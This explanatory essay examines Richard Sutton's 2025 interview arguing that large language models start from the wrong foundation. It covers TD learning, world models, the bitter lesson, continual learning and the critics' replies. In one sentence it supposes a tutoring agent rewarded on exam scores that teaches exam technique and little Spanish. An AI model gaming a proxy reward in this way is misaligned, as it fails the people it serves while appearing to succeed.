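# Richard Sutton's 2025 case against the large language model consensus, and what it says about independent judgement in research

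## What did Sutton say, and did he give researchers advice?

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to get more reward. He worked with Andrew Barto, his former doctoral advisor, and others to develop temporal difference (TD) learning and policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust how a program chooses its actions. The computing society ACM (2025) gave him and Barto the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for this work.

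Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sutton for a little over an hour in *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, released on 26 September 2025 (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Most of the conversation concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Patel presented the field's prevailing view that LLMs are the right foundation for more general AI, and Sutton disagreed almost from his first answer. Sutton also described, in a few sentences, how he has worked for long stretches out of step with other researchers, and readers have taken this as advice. His case against LLMs and his way of working should be judged separately, since a researcher can work sensibly and still be wrong about language models, or be right about them by luck.

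### Predicting the next word and learning from reward

An LLM's training begins with next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given the opening of a passage a person wrote, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token the person actually wrote.

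Suppose the passage runs "She put the kettle on the" and the next word is "stove" (all the numbers here are made up). If the network gave "stove" a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.39. A probability of 0.5 would have given a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 a loss of zero. The program slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, to make "stove" more likely in that context, then moves on to the next token. It does this trillions of times. The target at every step comes from what a person wrote, and the loss doesn't depend on whether there was a kettle or what happened after someone put it on the stove.

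Reinforcement learning needs no such target. In *Machine Learning*, Sutton defined it for the computer scientist Tom Mitchell as "learning from experience by trial and error to achieve a goal". Mitchell used chess as an example. One way to train a chess program is to have a teacher name the correct move in every position. In reinforcement learning, the program plays without a teacher and receives the result at the end of the game. The result comes as a reward, a number that measures how well the program is doing at its goal, such as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

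The difficulty is that the reward may come forty moves after the move that earned it. TD learning deals with this by way of a value function, which is the program's own learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a given situation. In this game the value of a position is simply the program's estimate of its chance of winning. Say it rates a position at 0.5, captures a piece, and rates the new position at 0.7. The TD error is

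δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is any reward that arrives at this step, V(s) and V(s′) are the values before and after, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The game is still going on, so r is 0; with no discounting γ is 1. That leaves δ = 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The program now moves its earlier prediction part of the way towards the later one, by a fraction called the step size. With a step size of 0.1 the old value rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52.

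So the program learns something before the game ends. The same error can also change how it plays. Sutton told Patel that the rise in the program's expectation of winning immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture. He thinks the same mechanism can work over much longer periods. A company founder may wait ten years for a payoff, but each sign of progress raises the expected outcome and so reinforces the step that led to it.

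The idea for TD learning came from the study of animals. Sutton told Mitchell that when an animal presses a bar for food, it hears the delivery machinery just before the food arrives, and after a while the noise itself becomes rewarding. He called TD learning "the best thing I ever did". Gerald Tesauro had the first practical success with it in 1992, when he published TD-Gammon, a program that used the method to play backgammon at the level of the world's best players.

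One system can have both kinds of training. ACM noted in its award announcement that ChatGPT was trained in two phases, and that the second used reinforcement learning to bring the model's answers closer to what people expect. Sutton therefore objects to what comes first in training and to the source of the system's knowledge.

### His position, and the words "dead end"

For Sutton, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and knowledge is something an agent can check by predicting what will happen and seeing whether it does. He argues that an LLM learns what a person would say in a given situation, which gives it neither a goal in the world nor a model of it. He would build an agent from four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function, a perception component that identifies the agent's situation, and a model that predicts the results of its actions. All four would keep learning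 for as long as the agent runs, with no separate training phase, because the world is too large for anyone to give the agent all the knowledge it needs beforehand. Patel suggested that an LLM could supply such an agent's starting knowledge. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle but expects it to fail in practice, for reasons he gave in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", where he argued that general methods using ever more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

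The phrase "dead end" comes from Patel's title and introduction, and Sutton does not use it in the conversation. Sutton said that trying to get by without a goal, or any sense of better and worse, is "starting in the wrong place". This is a weaker claim than calling LLMs a dead end, because research that starts in the wrong place may still achieve a good deal, though less than it would have from a better start. Patel also summarised Sutton's view in what he called a steel man (the strongest version of someone else's view), saying that LLMs cannot learn on the job, that no amount of scaling will change that, and that a new architecture will make them obsolete. This is a fair reading of where Sutton's argument leads, but it mostly emphasises continual learning (learning during use by changing the network's weights), whereas Sutton kept returning to goals.

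Sutton was also more generous to LLMs than the title suggests. When asked what had surprised him in his career, he named them first, because nobody had expected artificial neural networks to be so good at language. In a 2026 conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called them "an amazing scientific breakthrough". He was frustrated by the pretence that fluent language is all of intelligence, when he would put it at a fifth or a quarter. His praise was not a retreat from his criticism, since he said in the same conversation that LLMs "might be at risk" once agents can learn continually.

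By then he had a commercial stake in the answer. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reported that he and Javed, his former student, had left the AI company Keen Technologies to start a company in Toronto that would build agents on these principles. This is a reason to examine his arguments closely, but it hardly explains them, since he had held the main ideas for decades.

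At the end of the interview, Sutton also claims that digital intelligence or augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity. His case about language models does not depend on this claim.

### The passages that readers took as advice

Nowhere in the interview does Sutton tell researchers to resist a consensus. What he does say comes in two places.

The earlier remark comes from his first answer. Patel had asked what people steeped in LLMs were missing, and Sutton replied that the field is prone to "bandwagons and fashions" and so loses track of basic things, by which he meant reinforcement learning above all. This is a complaint about the field, and he had made it before. A year earlier, in *Rich Sutton's New Path for AI* (2024), a podcast page from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where he is chief scientific advisor, he objected that researchers work on what they can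 already do and no longer notice what they can't. A month before the interview, the abstract of his talk in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) said more bluntly that AI had become a huge industry and had to a large extent "lost its way".

The passage people quote most readily comes about three quarters of an hour in. Sutton, a chess player, was describing his pleasure at AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and at how it gave up pieces for a positional advantage that might take a long time to matter. He said this fitted his view of things, and then called himself "in some sense a contrarian". He said he is content to be "out of sync" with his field for a long time, perhaps decades, because he has occasionally turned out to be right.

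Sutton is describing his own temperament in this sentence, not giving researchers a rule such as "hold your ground and wait", and the reason he gives for it is modest. "Occasionally" allows for many other times when he was wrong or the matter was never settled. He does not say how often a researcher in his position should expect to be right, or what they might lose by waiting. Anyone who wants a rule would have to work out both, and the rule might still be unsound.

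Sutton then partly withdrew the label of contrarian, telling Patel he would rather count as a "classicist". To avoid feeling that his thinking is strange, he said, he looks beyond his own field to what people in many disciplines have thought about the mind over its history, and compared with them he does not feel out of step. This changes what other researchers could imitate. A contrarian is guided by the current majority, if only to oppose it, while Sutton claims to be guided by a larger and older group. He therefore also relies on agreement with others, though not with the current majority in his field. He repeated the point more forcefully to Sequoia Capital in 2026, saying, "I'm not weird. The field is weird." Before the present excitement, he said, nobody needed the term "continual learning", because all learning was continual.

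### The guidance he did give

Sutton gives his most direct advice in Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner*, a profile from 5 March 2025. He says that "there are no authorities in science" and that nobody needs permission to question things. He advises anyone who wants other people to care about their ideas to care about them first, by getting a notebook, writing their thoughts down, challenging them and developing them until they are worth sharing.

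If science has no authorities, then rank is no reason to accept a claim. There are still ordinary reasons to take a consensus seriously, such as the evidence behind it and the number of capable people who have looked for the flaw. Sutton's own rank doesn't count either, so his prize is no reason to think he is right about LLMs. The habit that goes with the slogan is largely self-criticism, followed by criticism from other people. The Amii profile describes him pressing students on their ideas in corners and waiting areas, and bringing questions to the summer talks he founded, where students and other researchers try out unfinished work.

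Later that month, he said in Amii's *How A.M. Turing Award Winner Rich Sutton Changed AI* (2025) that a person's most important contribution is something that seems obvious to them, and that the danger is never realising that other people don't see it. This helps explain why he kept telling Patel that things were obvious. It is less useful for deciding whether to trust an idea, because mistakes can seem obvious too.

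None of this was new in 2025. A listener's notes on a lecture he gave at a 2019 summer school, *Advice and Perspectives on RL Research Frontiers*, already have the line about authorities, next to a reminder to be ambitious but also humble. They also list what he suggested doing when a big question has one stuck:

- define your own terms
- think of several alternatives
- ask what properties a solution would need to have
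- retreat to a clearer question

On a panel at the same school, Sutton recommended keeping a research journal and writing perhaps a page a day, according to notes by Michael Zhang, a doctoral student who attended.

Sutton was most explicit about choosing problems when he spoke with Mitchell. He said doctoral students should take on the really hard questions, including those where people have tried for years and failed, because a scientist's job is to identify what we don't know and work on it. He contrasted this with picking something that already works and turning it into a big demonstration or a start-up. His own students were working on one hard question, how a network can learn representations that make later learning easier. The other he suggested was how an agent can plan with a model of the world that it has learned for itself. His test is that nobody yet knows how to solve the problem,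 which can be true of very fashionable problems too.

The closest Sutton comes to telling researchers to go against the field is in a second-hand report. DataFunTalk's *Interview with Rich Sutton on Continuous Learning, Reinforcement Learning, and the Future of AI*, a condensed account of another podcast, reports that he recommends young researchers stay neutral towards popular trends and be willing to be contrarian in order to explore neglected directions. It doesn't quote him on this, so the wording may not be his. If it is, being neutral is different from being opposed, since a researcher who is neutral about a trend may look into it and decide to join.

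## Why does Sutton think LLMs learn from the wrong thing?

Sutton gave Patel four reasons: LLMs have no goal, they have no model of the world, animals don't learn the way LLMs do, and the world is too big for anyone to teach in advance. He didn't separate these in conversation, but some are much stronger than others, and a reader could accept the last while rejecting the rest.

### Goals and ground truth

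Patel's suggestion that an LLM could supply an agent's starting knowledge, or prior, has a practical basis. A model trained on human text gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can reward those answers and make them more common. Suppose, for illustration, that the right answer is ten tokens long and each token is chosen from 50,000. A network choosing at random would produce that answer about once in 10⁴⁷ tries, so in practice it would never receive a reward. If training on text has raised its success rate to one in a hundred, a thousand tries would produce about ten rewards to learn from.

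Sutton wouldn't accept that this starting point counts as prior knowledge at all. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A prior is an initial belief about what is true or right, so there has to be something for it to be right about.
2. An action is right if it serves a goal, which in reinforcement learning means that it brings reward.
3. An LLM has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say.
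4. What it takes from human text is therefore not prior knowledge.

Patel disputed the third step, saying that LLMs do have a goal, which is next-token prediction. Sutton replied that this isn't a substantive goal, because it doesn't change the world and predicting tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive. He is right about the first phase of training. In the kettle passage, the next word is "stove" whatever the network predicted, whereas a chess program's move changes the position it faces next. A system that only predicts a fixed text therefore isn't intelligent by Sutton's definition, which he takes from the computer scientist John McCarthy.

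The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the goal can come later. Someone who studies a book of chess openings without playing has no games to win. Once she starts playing, she can learn from her results which parts of the book were sound, and her reading becomes prior knowledge in Sutton's sense. The same is true of a network that learns first from text and then from reward.

Patel pointed out that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they seemed to have the goal of getting mathematics problems right. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because finding a proof is a definite goal, and working out the consequences of assumptions is closer to ordinary planning than to learning about the physical world. He explained the difference more clearly to Sequoia Capital in 2026. In Go and mathematics, we already know the model because the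 rules fix what each move or step of a proof leads to, whereas in the empirical world an agent has to find out what its actions lead to.

This concession weakens his argument considerably. If reinforcement learning can give an LLM the goal of finding a proof, then the lack of a goal is a feature of one phase of training, not of LLMs in general. His remaining claim is really about world models, and it applies only where nobody knows the rules and the agent must learn the consequences of its actions.

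### World models and surprise

Sutton denies that LLMs have a world model, which would let them predict what will happen. He says people have such models and LLMs only mimic people. Patel pointed out that you can ask an LLM to predict what a user will say next. Sutton agreed that it would answer properly, but denied that this was a prediction in any sense that matters, since the LLM would not be surprised if the user said something else, and would not change in response. Patel asked whether next-token prediction was exactly that, a guess followed by an update on the surprise. Sutton said it was not, because the next token is what the LLM itself should say, not what the world gives back.

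He is making two claims here, one about what an LLM predicts and one about whether it changes in response to its mistakes. The first seems too strong. Human text is full of remarks followed by replies, and of experiments followed by their results. To predict such passages well, a network has to predict how people respond and how experiments turn out, at least as people report them. But it can't run the experiments itself while it trains on text, so if the reports share a mistake, it has no way to discover it.

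During the first phase of training, an LLM's mistakes change it, because the loss measures surprise and changes the weights at every step. After release, the weights normally stay fixed and only the context changes. The context is the text the model is processing, including the conversation so far and its own working. If a user tells a model on Monday that a client hates phone calls, the model will take this into account for the rest of the conversation. In a new conversation on Tuesday, the fact is gone unless some program has saved it and added it to the context.

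Patel thought real adaptation could be seen in the context, where a model working on a mathematics problem will try one approach, identify it as wrong and start again. A few weeks later, he interviewed Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early days. In the interview, *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Karpathy compared what is in the weights to a hazy memory of something you read a year ago, and what is in the context to working memory. Patel gave figures for the difference. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves room in the weights for roughly 0.07 bits per token. In the context, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, not understanding, but they fit Karpathy's observation that an LLM answers questions about a book far better when the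 chapter is in its context.

Sutton has given conflicting answers on whether adapting within a context counts as learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) describe a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that adapts its behaviour from experience. A footnote says it can do this by any means, including updating weights or adapting in context to feedback from the environment. About a year later, when an interviewer from Sequoia Capital brought up in-context learning and the memories assistants keep about users, Sutton dismissed both on the ground that the weights never change.

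Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder, gave a better reason in the same conversation. Some people lose proprioception, the sense of where their own limbs are, and can no longer walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. The brain had relied on that sense for twenty years, and it rebuilt the skill without it. Javed accepts that some of what an agent knows can be held in its context, but he doesn't think context alone could do this. So it would be fairer to say that surprise can change what an LLM does, but that it rarely changes the LLM permanently and doesn't build new concepts the way the original training did.

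Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thought much of this was a quarrel about words. He objected that Sutton's terms match neither their own definitions nor ordinary use, and that Sutton relies heavily on distinctions that don't matter. He saw a kind of essentialism in the argument, in which LLMs supposedly can't do one thing because they lack another, even when they are shown doing it. He did allow that an architecture built on continual learning might turn out to be better. He has a point about the vocabulary. Sutton uses "goal", "prediction" and "surprise" more narrowly than Patel does, which causes much of the friction in the interview.

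Still, a narrow definition is fine if it helps predict how a model will behave. The distinction between weights and context does help, since it suggests that a model will cope better with a new fact than with a skill that takes years to build. The distinction between having a goal and merely predicting helps far less once developers have trained the model on rewards.

### Infants, squirrels and seal hunters

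When Patel assumed that children begin by imitating, Sutton said "of course not". An infant waves its hands and moves its eyes around, and nobody gives it examples of the right movements. Sutton told Patel that animals learn by trying things and noticing what follows what, and that psychologists don't recognise imitation as a basic learning process. School is an exception that comes late and is found only in humans. He also thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be nearly all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language "just a small veneer" on top, so he concludes that a method squirrels don't use can't be the foundation of intelligence.

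Toddlers do imitate words, but this differs from supervised learning, in which the learner receives the correct output for each input. A child who hears "Paris" and says it back is copying a sound. For her to learn it by supervised learning, somebody would have to specify the movements of her tongue and vocal cords, which nobody can do. Javed told Sequoia Capital that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, he would make a different sound. An LLM learning from text, by contrast, receives the exact output it should have produced.

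In *Animals vs Ghosts*, a post he wrote after listening to the interview, Karpathy (2025) concedes to Sutton that animals watch demonstrations but no other animal directly controls their bodies. The nearest equivalent for an LLM, he suggests, would be to put a problem and a person's worked solution into the context, ask the model to solve the problem, and reward it if the answer is correct, which is reinforcement learning with a demonstration available to the model.

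Patel's objection came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures accumulate knowledge. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes a long series of steps, from making the bait and finding the seal to preparing the meat so it doesn't poison anyone. No individual could reason all of this out, so each generation has to copy its elders, perhaps with small adjustments, and knowledge builds up over many thousands of years. Sutton said he saw it the same way, but called such copying a small thing on top of trial-and-error and prediction learning.

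By this point Patel and Sutton agreed about how people learn to hunt seals, but they disagreed about which part of intelligence needs explaining. Patel wanted to know what lets humans, unlike squirrels, make semiconductors and go to the moon, while Sutton wanted to know what humans and squirrels share. If the aim is a machine that can do science and engineering, Patel's question seems more pressing, and "small" is the wrong word for knowledge that nobody could rediscover in a lifetime. Sutton partly conceded the point in 2026, when he told Sequoia Capital that learning from others is extremely important, though he still wouldn't call it supervised learning.

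Karpathy objects that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning program would. Evolution has already supplied most of what it needs, and much of what looks like learning in a young animal is the brain maturing. AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train models on human text from the internet. Karpathy calls this "our crappy evolution", a practical way of getting billions of weights to a useful starting point. He calls the result a ghost, an imperfect replica distilled from human documents, which developers may later be able to make more like an animal.

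He had seen the alternative fail at OpenAI. Before language models were useful as a starting point, he worked there on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel in an interview that pressing keys at random earned the agent so few rewards that it learned nothing.

In that interview, Patel took Sutton's side for a while. He argued that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so what we inherit through evolution must be more like a learning algorithm, whereas training on text gives a model knowledge. Karpathy accepted that there must be some "miraculous compression" in the genome, and said that training on text both fills the network with facts and builds the circuits that let it learn in context. He would like to keep the circuits and remove many of the facts, because he suspects that models rely too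 heavily on those facts.

The zebra example shows that the squirrel doesn't prove a single lifetime of experience is enough when starting from a blank network. It doesn't show that animals learn by imitation, and Karpathy doesn't say it does. It also doesn't refute Sutton outright, because he has never insisted on a blank start. He told Sequoia Capital that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and that animals are an inspiration for AI and not a constraint on it. But if animals don't constrain AI, Sutton can't use how squirrels learn to show how machines must learn.

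### A world too big to teach

The best of Sutton's arguments came up when Patel described a person starting a new job. Much of what makes employees useful is what they learn on the job, such as how the company works and what each client prefers. Sutton said the crux was the big world hypothesis. As he explained more fully to Sequoia Capital, the world is massively more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is in. Nobody can know that beforehand, so the agent must keep learning.

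If two agents each have n bits of memory, one would need all n bits to hold a complete record of the other's memory, leaving nothing for the rest of the world or for itself. Building a bigger agent doesn't help if the others grow too. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), several of them from Sutton's university, note that this hypothesis is a common reason for studying continual learning. Researchers usually build it into an experiment by explicitly limiting the agent, and that limit can be arbitrary. Lewandowski and colleagues propose a version in which the agent is part of the world it is learning about, so it remains constrained whatever its capacity.

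Sutton calls synthetic data, which developers generate by program when human text runs short, a big mistake for the same reason, because a program can generate only a small world. Sonya Huang, one of the Sequoia interviewers, objected that newer self-driving car companies do most of their training in simulation, with good results. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator and keep correcting it against real roads. He wants the agent to learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. His objection is fair as a complaint about cost and generality, though Huang's example shows that people can make a simulated world large enough for a valuable job.

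Patel more or less accepted the big world hypothesis, saying that an agent would need this kind of learning whether or not it began as an LLM. The argument counts against freezing a system after training, but has no bearing on what the system should learn from beforehand. Javed likewise said that developers can do all the pre-training they like, and that the fault is that the learning then stops. He acknowledged that Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, still updates the weights of its code-completion model using data from many users. He counts that as continual learning, but considers it inefficient because a user who wants to teach the model something specific is competing with everybody else.

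### The agent Sutton would build instead

Sutton would start from what he calls the stream, the sequence of sensation, action and reward that repeats for as long as the agent exists. The agent learns from the stream, and its knowledge consists of claims about what will follow what in the stream. It can check those claims against what comes next, which is the ground truth he thinks LLMs lack.

An agent that arranges meetings for a company shows how his four components work together. Its perception component turns the emails it has seen into a summary of the current situation: a client hasn't replied for two days. The policy chooses to send a reminder. The transition model, Sutton's name for the agent's model of the world, predicts a reply by evening, but none comes. The agent revises the transition model so that it gives a lower chance of this client answering a reminder. The value function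 had been predicting a successful meeting. Its estimate now falls, and through TD learning the fall makes the policy less likely to choose a reminder next time. Later, without anyone telling it that it should have phoned, the agent tries telephoning, the client picks up, and the estimate rises again.

Patel doubted that a single reward number could convey everything an employee learns in a new job. Sutton answered that it doesn't have to, because the transition model learns from every sensation, and reward is a small, though crucial, part of what it predicts. That seems right in principle, but Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he sees no instances in the field of an agent learning a model and then planning with it. He suspected there might be a counterexample, and MuZero, a DeepMind program, is one. It learned its own model of each game and planned with that. Javed then narrowed the claim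 to models built from abstractions the agent has discovered for itself, such as "take a flight to another city", rather than predictions about the next second.

Sutton set out the wider programme in an April 2025 paper with David Silver, a former student of his who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. They expect agents to live in long streams of experience instead of short conversations, to act through sensors and software as well as dialogue, and to plan by predicting the effects of their actions. The most distinctive part of the paper concerns reward. An expert who reads a cake recipe and marks it as good is judging it before anyone has baked it, and an agent trained on such marks can't find a better recipe that the expert fails to appreciate. If somebody eats the cake and reports that it was tasty, Silver and Sutton call that report a grounded reward, because it measures a consequence of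 the recipe. A health assistant's reward might likewise combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and step count.

Someone still has to choose the measurements, and they may choose badly. An agent rewarded for a pupil's Spanish exam results, for example, might teach exam technique and very little Spanish. Silver and Sutton propose a second network that sets the weight of each measurement and adjusts those weights according to how satisfied users say they are. This brings back human judgement, though people are now judging results.

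"Welcome to the Era of Experience" is friendlier to LLMs than the interview. Silver and Sutton say that imitating humans "in isolation" is unlikely to produce superhuman intelligence in many important areas, which leaves room for imitation as a first step. They think today's technology is already a strong enough foundation if researchers choose the right algorithms, and they suggest that the era of experience may have begun with LLMs. One of their examples is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

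## Is starting from human text holding AI back?

Sutton's main objection to building on LLMs was historical. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge could work in principle, but that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad". He had in mind the history he described in his 2019 essay.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use a great deal of computation win in the end, and by a large margin. He explains that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers plan as if the amount they can afford were fixed. If it were, building in what people know about a problem would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But if the computation a given budget buys doubles every eighteen months, it grows fourfold over a three-year project, and some clever chess knowledge might help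 a program as much as that increase would. Over ten years it grows about a hundredfold, and a method that can use all of it will probably have overtaken one that can't.

He gave four main cases. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. This dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also used self-play, learning a value function from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that did much more computing. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs that looked for edges or cylinders, until neural networks that learn their own features did far better.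 Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first and pleased the researcher, but then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search or learning.

Sutton chose these cases knowing how they had ended, and in most of them success is easy to measure. They show that the pattern recurs, but not how often. The lesson also leaves room for cleverness. Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation.

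The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Convolutional networks, which had succeeded in computer vision, work well because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Learning this from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. These networks also lack some human abilities, such as a stable sense of colour under different lighting. Brooks mentioned a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No driver would do that, because drivers know that stop signs are red. If the remedy is a bigger data set with better labels, people are still supplying the knowledge. He wanted researchers to count everything a system requires, including human work and electricity.

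Brooks is right about the ingenuity, and Sutton had partly admitted it when he wrote that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because building in one fact about images and letting the network learn the rest takes far less human input than writing a detector for every kind of object. Brooks's objection is stronger for data, because the human contribution there has to grow with the system.

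### LLMs on both sides of the lesson

LLMs learn by a general method that improves with more computation, not from hand-written rules of grammar, so many people have cited Sutton's essay in favour of scaling them up. But in the first phase of training, they learn from human writing. When Patel raised this, Sutton called it an interesting question and said LLMs would become another instance of the lesson if systems that learn from experience overtook them. By 2026 he had settled on an answer, telling Sequoia Capital that LLMs are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. He said text from the internet allowed enormous scaling, but the internet is finite, so relying on human knowledge eventually holds the system back.

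Only the positive half has happened so far. The negative half is a forecast, and it goes beyond Sutton's 2019 essay. There he counted deep learning's success in speech recognition as a win for computation, even though it depended on huge training sets of human speech. "Human knowledge" in that essay mostly meant theories that researchers wrote into their programs, but he now includes data that people produce. The extension is reasonable, since a method that needs ever more human writing will struggle when the writing runs out. But it is a new argument, and the examples in the 2019 essay do little to support it.

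Developers hope to get round the shortage with synthetic data. Javed objected in the Sequoia conversation that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. Huang suggested that the training loss determines this, and he asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. He imagined a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. The drone could learn by flying, whereas developers would need experts to work out the right data before generating any.

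That is persuasive for the drone but much less so for mathematics, where a proof checker identified which of AlphaProof's proofs were valid. Silver and Sutton count this as learning from experience, so whether using machine-made data is a mistake seems to depend on what checks it.

### Lock-in and the two Go programs

Sutton argues that starting from human knowledge turns out badly because people "get locked into the human knowledge approach" and then lose to methods that scale. He admitted to Patel that he was speculating about the psychology. He puts it more plainly in the essay, where he writes that time spent on one approach is taken from the other, and that people become committed to what they have invested in.

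Two DeepMind programs are the closest thing to an experiment on this question. AlphaGo learned first from human games of Go and then by playing itself, while AlphaZero started with only the rules. Both played better than any human, but AlphaZero was stronger. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that AlphaZero's success made him feel vindicated, though he added that it "could have gone either way" because prior knowledge can help.

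The result supports the bitter lesson, because with enough computation the human games were no longer useful. But it is evidence against lock-in. David Silver worked on both programs, and the same laboratory that had started from human games dropped them within two years of AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol. Commercial pressure might still keep a laboratory using one approach after its researchers would like to abandon it, but that is a different claim from Sutton's.

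Go is also unusually well suited to a program that starts from nothing. The rules provide a perfect simulator, and one side wins even when both play at random, so every game produces a reward. A network that wrote random symbols would almost never produce a proof that earned a reward.

### Patel's case for a human stage

Eight days after releasing the interview, Patel published his second thoughts in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He first made Sutton's case more strongly than he had in the interview. Most of the computation used for an LLM goes into running it, when it learns nothing. Training is also inefficient, requiring the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. Even the reinforcement learning uses exercises people built to teach particular skills.

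He then disagreed with Sutton's sharp division between imitation and reinforcement learning. In his view, next-token prediction is reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, where the reward depends on how well the LLM predicted the token.

The mathematics partly bears him out. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the word the person wrote. Suppose we train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when it happens to choose that word and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is then p, and the average update follows the gradient of p, the direction in which p rises fastest:

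∇p = p ∇ln p

Ordinary training on text follows ∇ln p. Reinforcement learning pushes the weights in the same direction on average, but its update is smaller by a factor of p. If the network gives "stove" a probability of 0.25, the update is a quarter of the size. If it gives the right word one chance in 50,000, the average update is almost nothing, because the network rarely produces that word and so is rarely rewarded for it. Imitation is like reinforcement learning with the answer supplied, so it is a very fast way to begin. But it still lacks what Sutton cares about, an action that changes what happens next.

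Patel's best-known argument is an analogy he took from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who compared the text used in training to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels aren't renewable, but civilisation couldn't have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels and fusion plants. Human text may likewise be a plentiful resource that gets AI to the next stage. Patel expects that learning from scratch will probably win eventually, as it did with AlphaZero. But AlphaGo, which started from human games, was already superhuman, so he argues that human data needn't be harmful, though it stops helping much at large enough scale. He compared Sutton's objection to telling someone pasteurising milk not to boil it because it will be served cold.

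His evidence was that models trained on text and then by reinforcement learning had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and written whole working applications. Nobody knew how to achieve this by reinforcement learning alone. This is good evidence that text can be a useful start, but it doesn't show that text is necessary, since Go turned out not to require human data. The analogy also partly supports Sutton, because economies built on fossil fuels have found them hard to give up.

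Patel conceded most on continual learning. A model rewarded only for the final outcome learns about one bit per episode, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of one in a hundred, it averages 0.08 bits. Animals plainly learn far more than this from what they observe. Patel suggested letting a model retrain itself as one of its tools, with reinforcement learning rewarding it for teaching itself well, but he was agnostic about whether this would work. He still expects LLMs to reach human-level general intelligence first, and then to build successors along Sutton's lines.

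### Discovery, with and without a checker

Sutton's June 2026 talk *AI Creativity and Discovery* put his objection in a form that is easier to test. It opened with an old joke about a reviewer who calls a piece of research both novel and good, except that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He thinks this describes generative AI, because what is good in its output comes from the training data and what is new comes from random choices. Discovery requires trying many things, judging which worked and keeping those. A model trained only on examples generates variations but can't judge them as it runs, so it loses any good new ideas it produces.

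Sutton's claim was narrower than The Decoder's later summary of it, which was that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries. According to The Decoder's fuller report, *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he was criticising "ordinary" generative AI. He credited both AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's LLM-based programming agent, with true discovery, and accepted that developers have extended some language models beyond supervised learning. Since developers now routinely add reinforcement learning to their leading models, his criticism applies to fewer of them than the headline suggests.

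The most impressive results since then are in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) and published a version of the proof in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The same month it released a machine-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), a committee of outside experts, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, accepted the proof but said that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the human work behind it. In papers dated 4 December, another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture,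 a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

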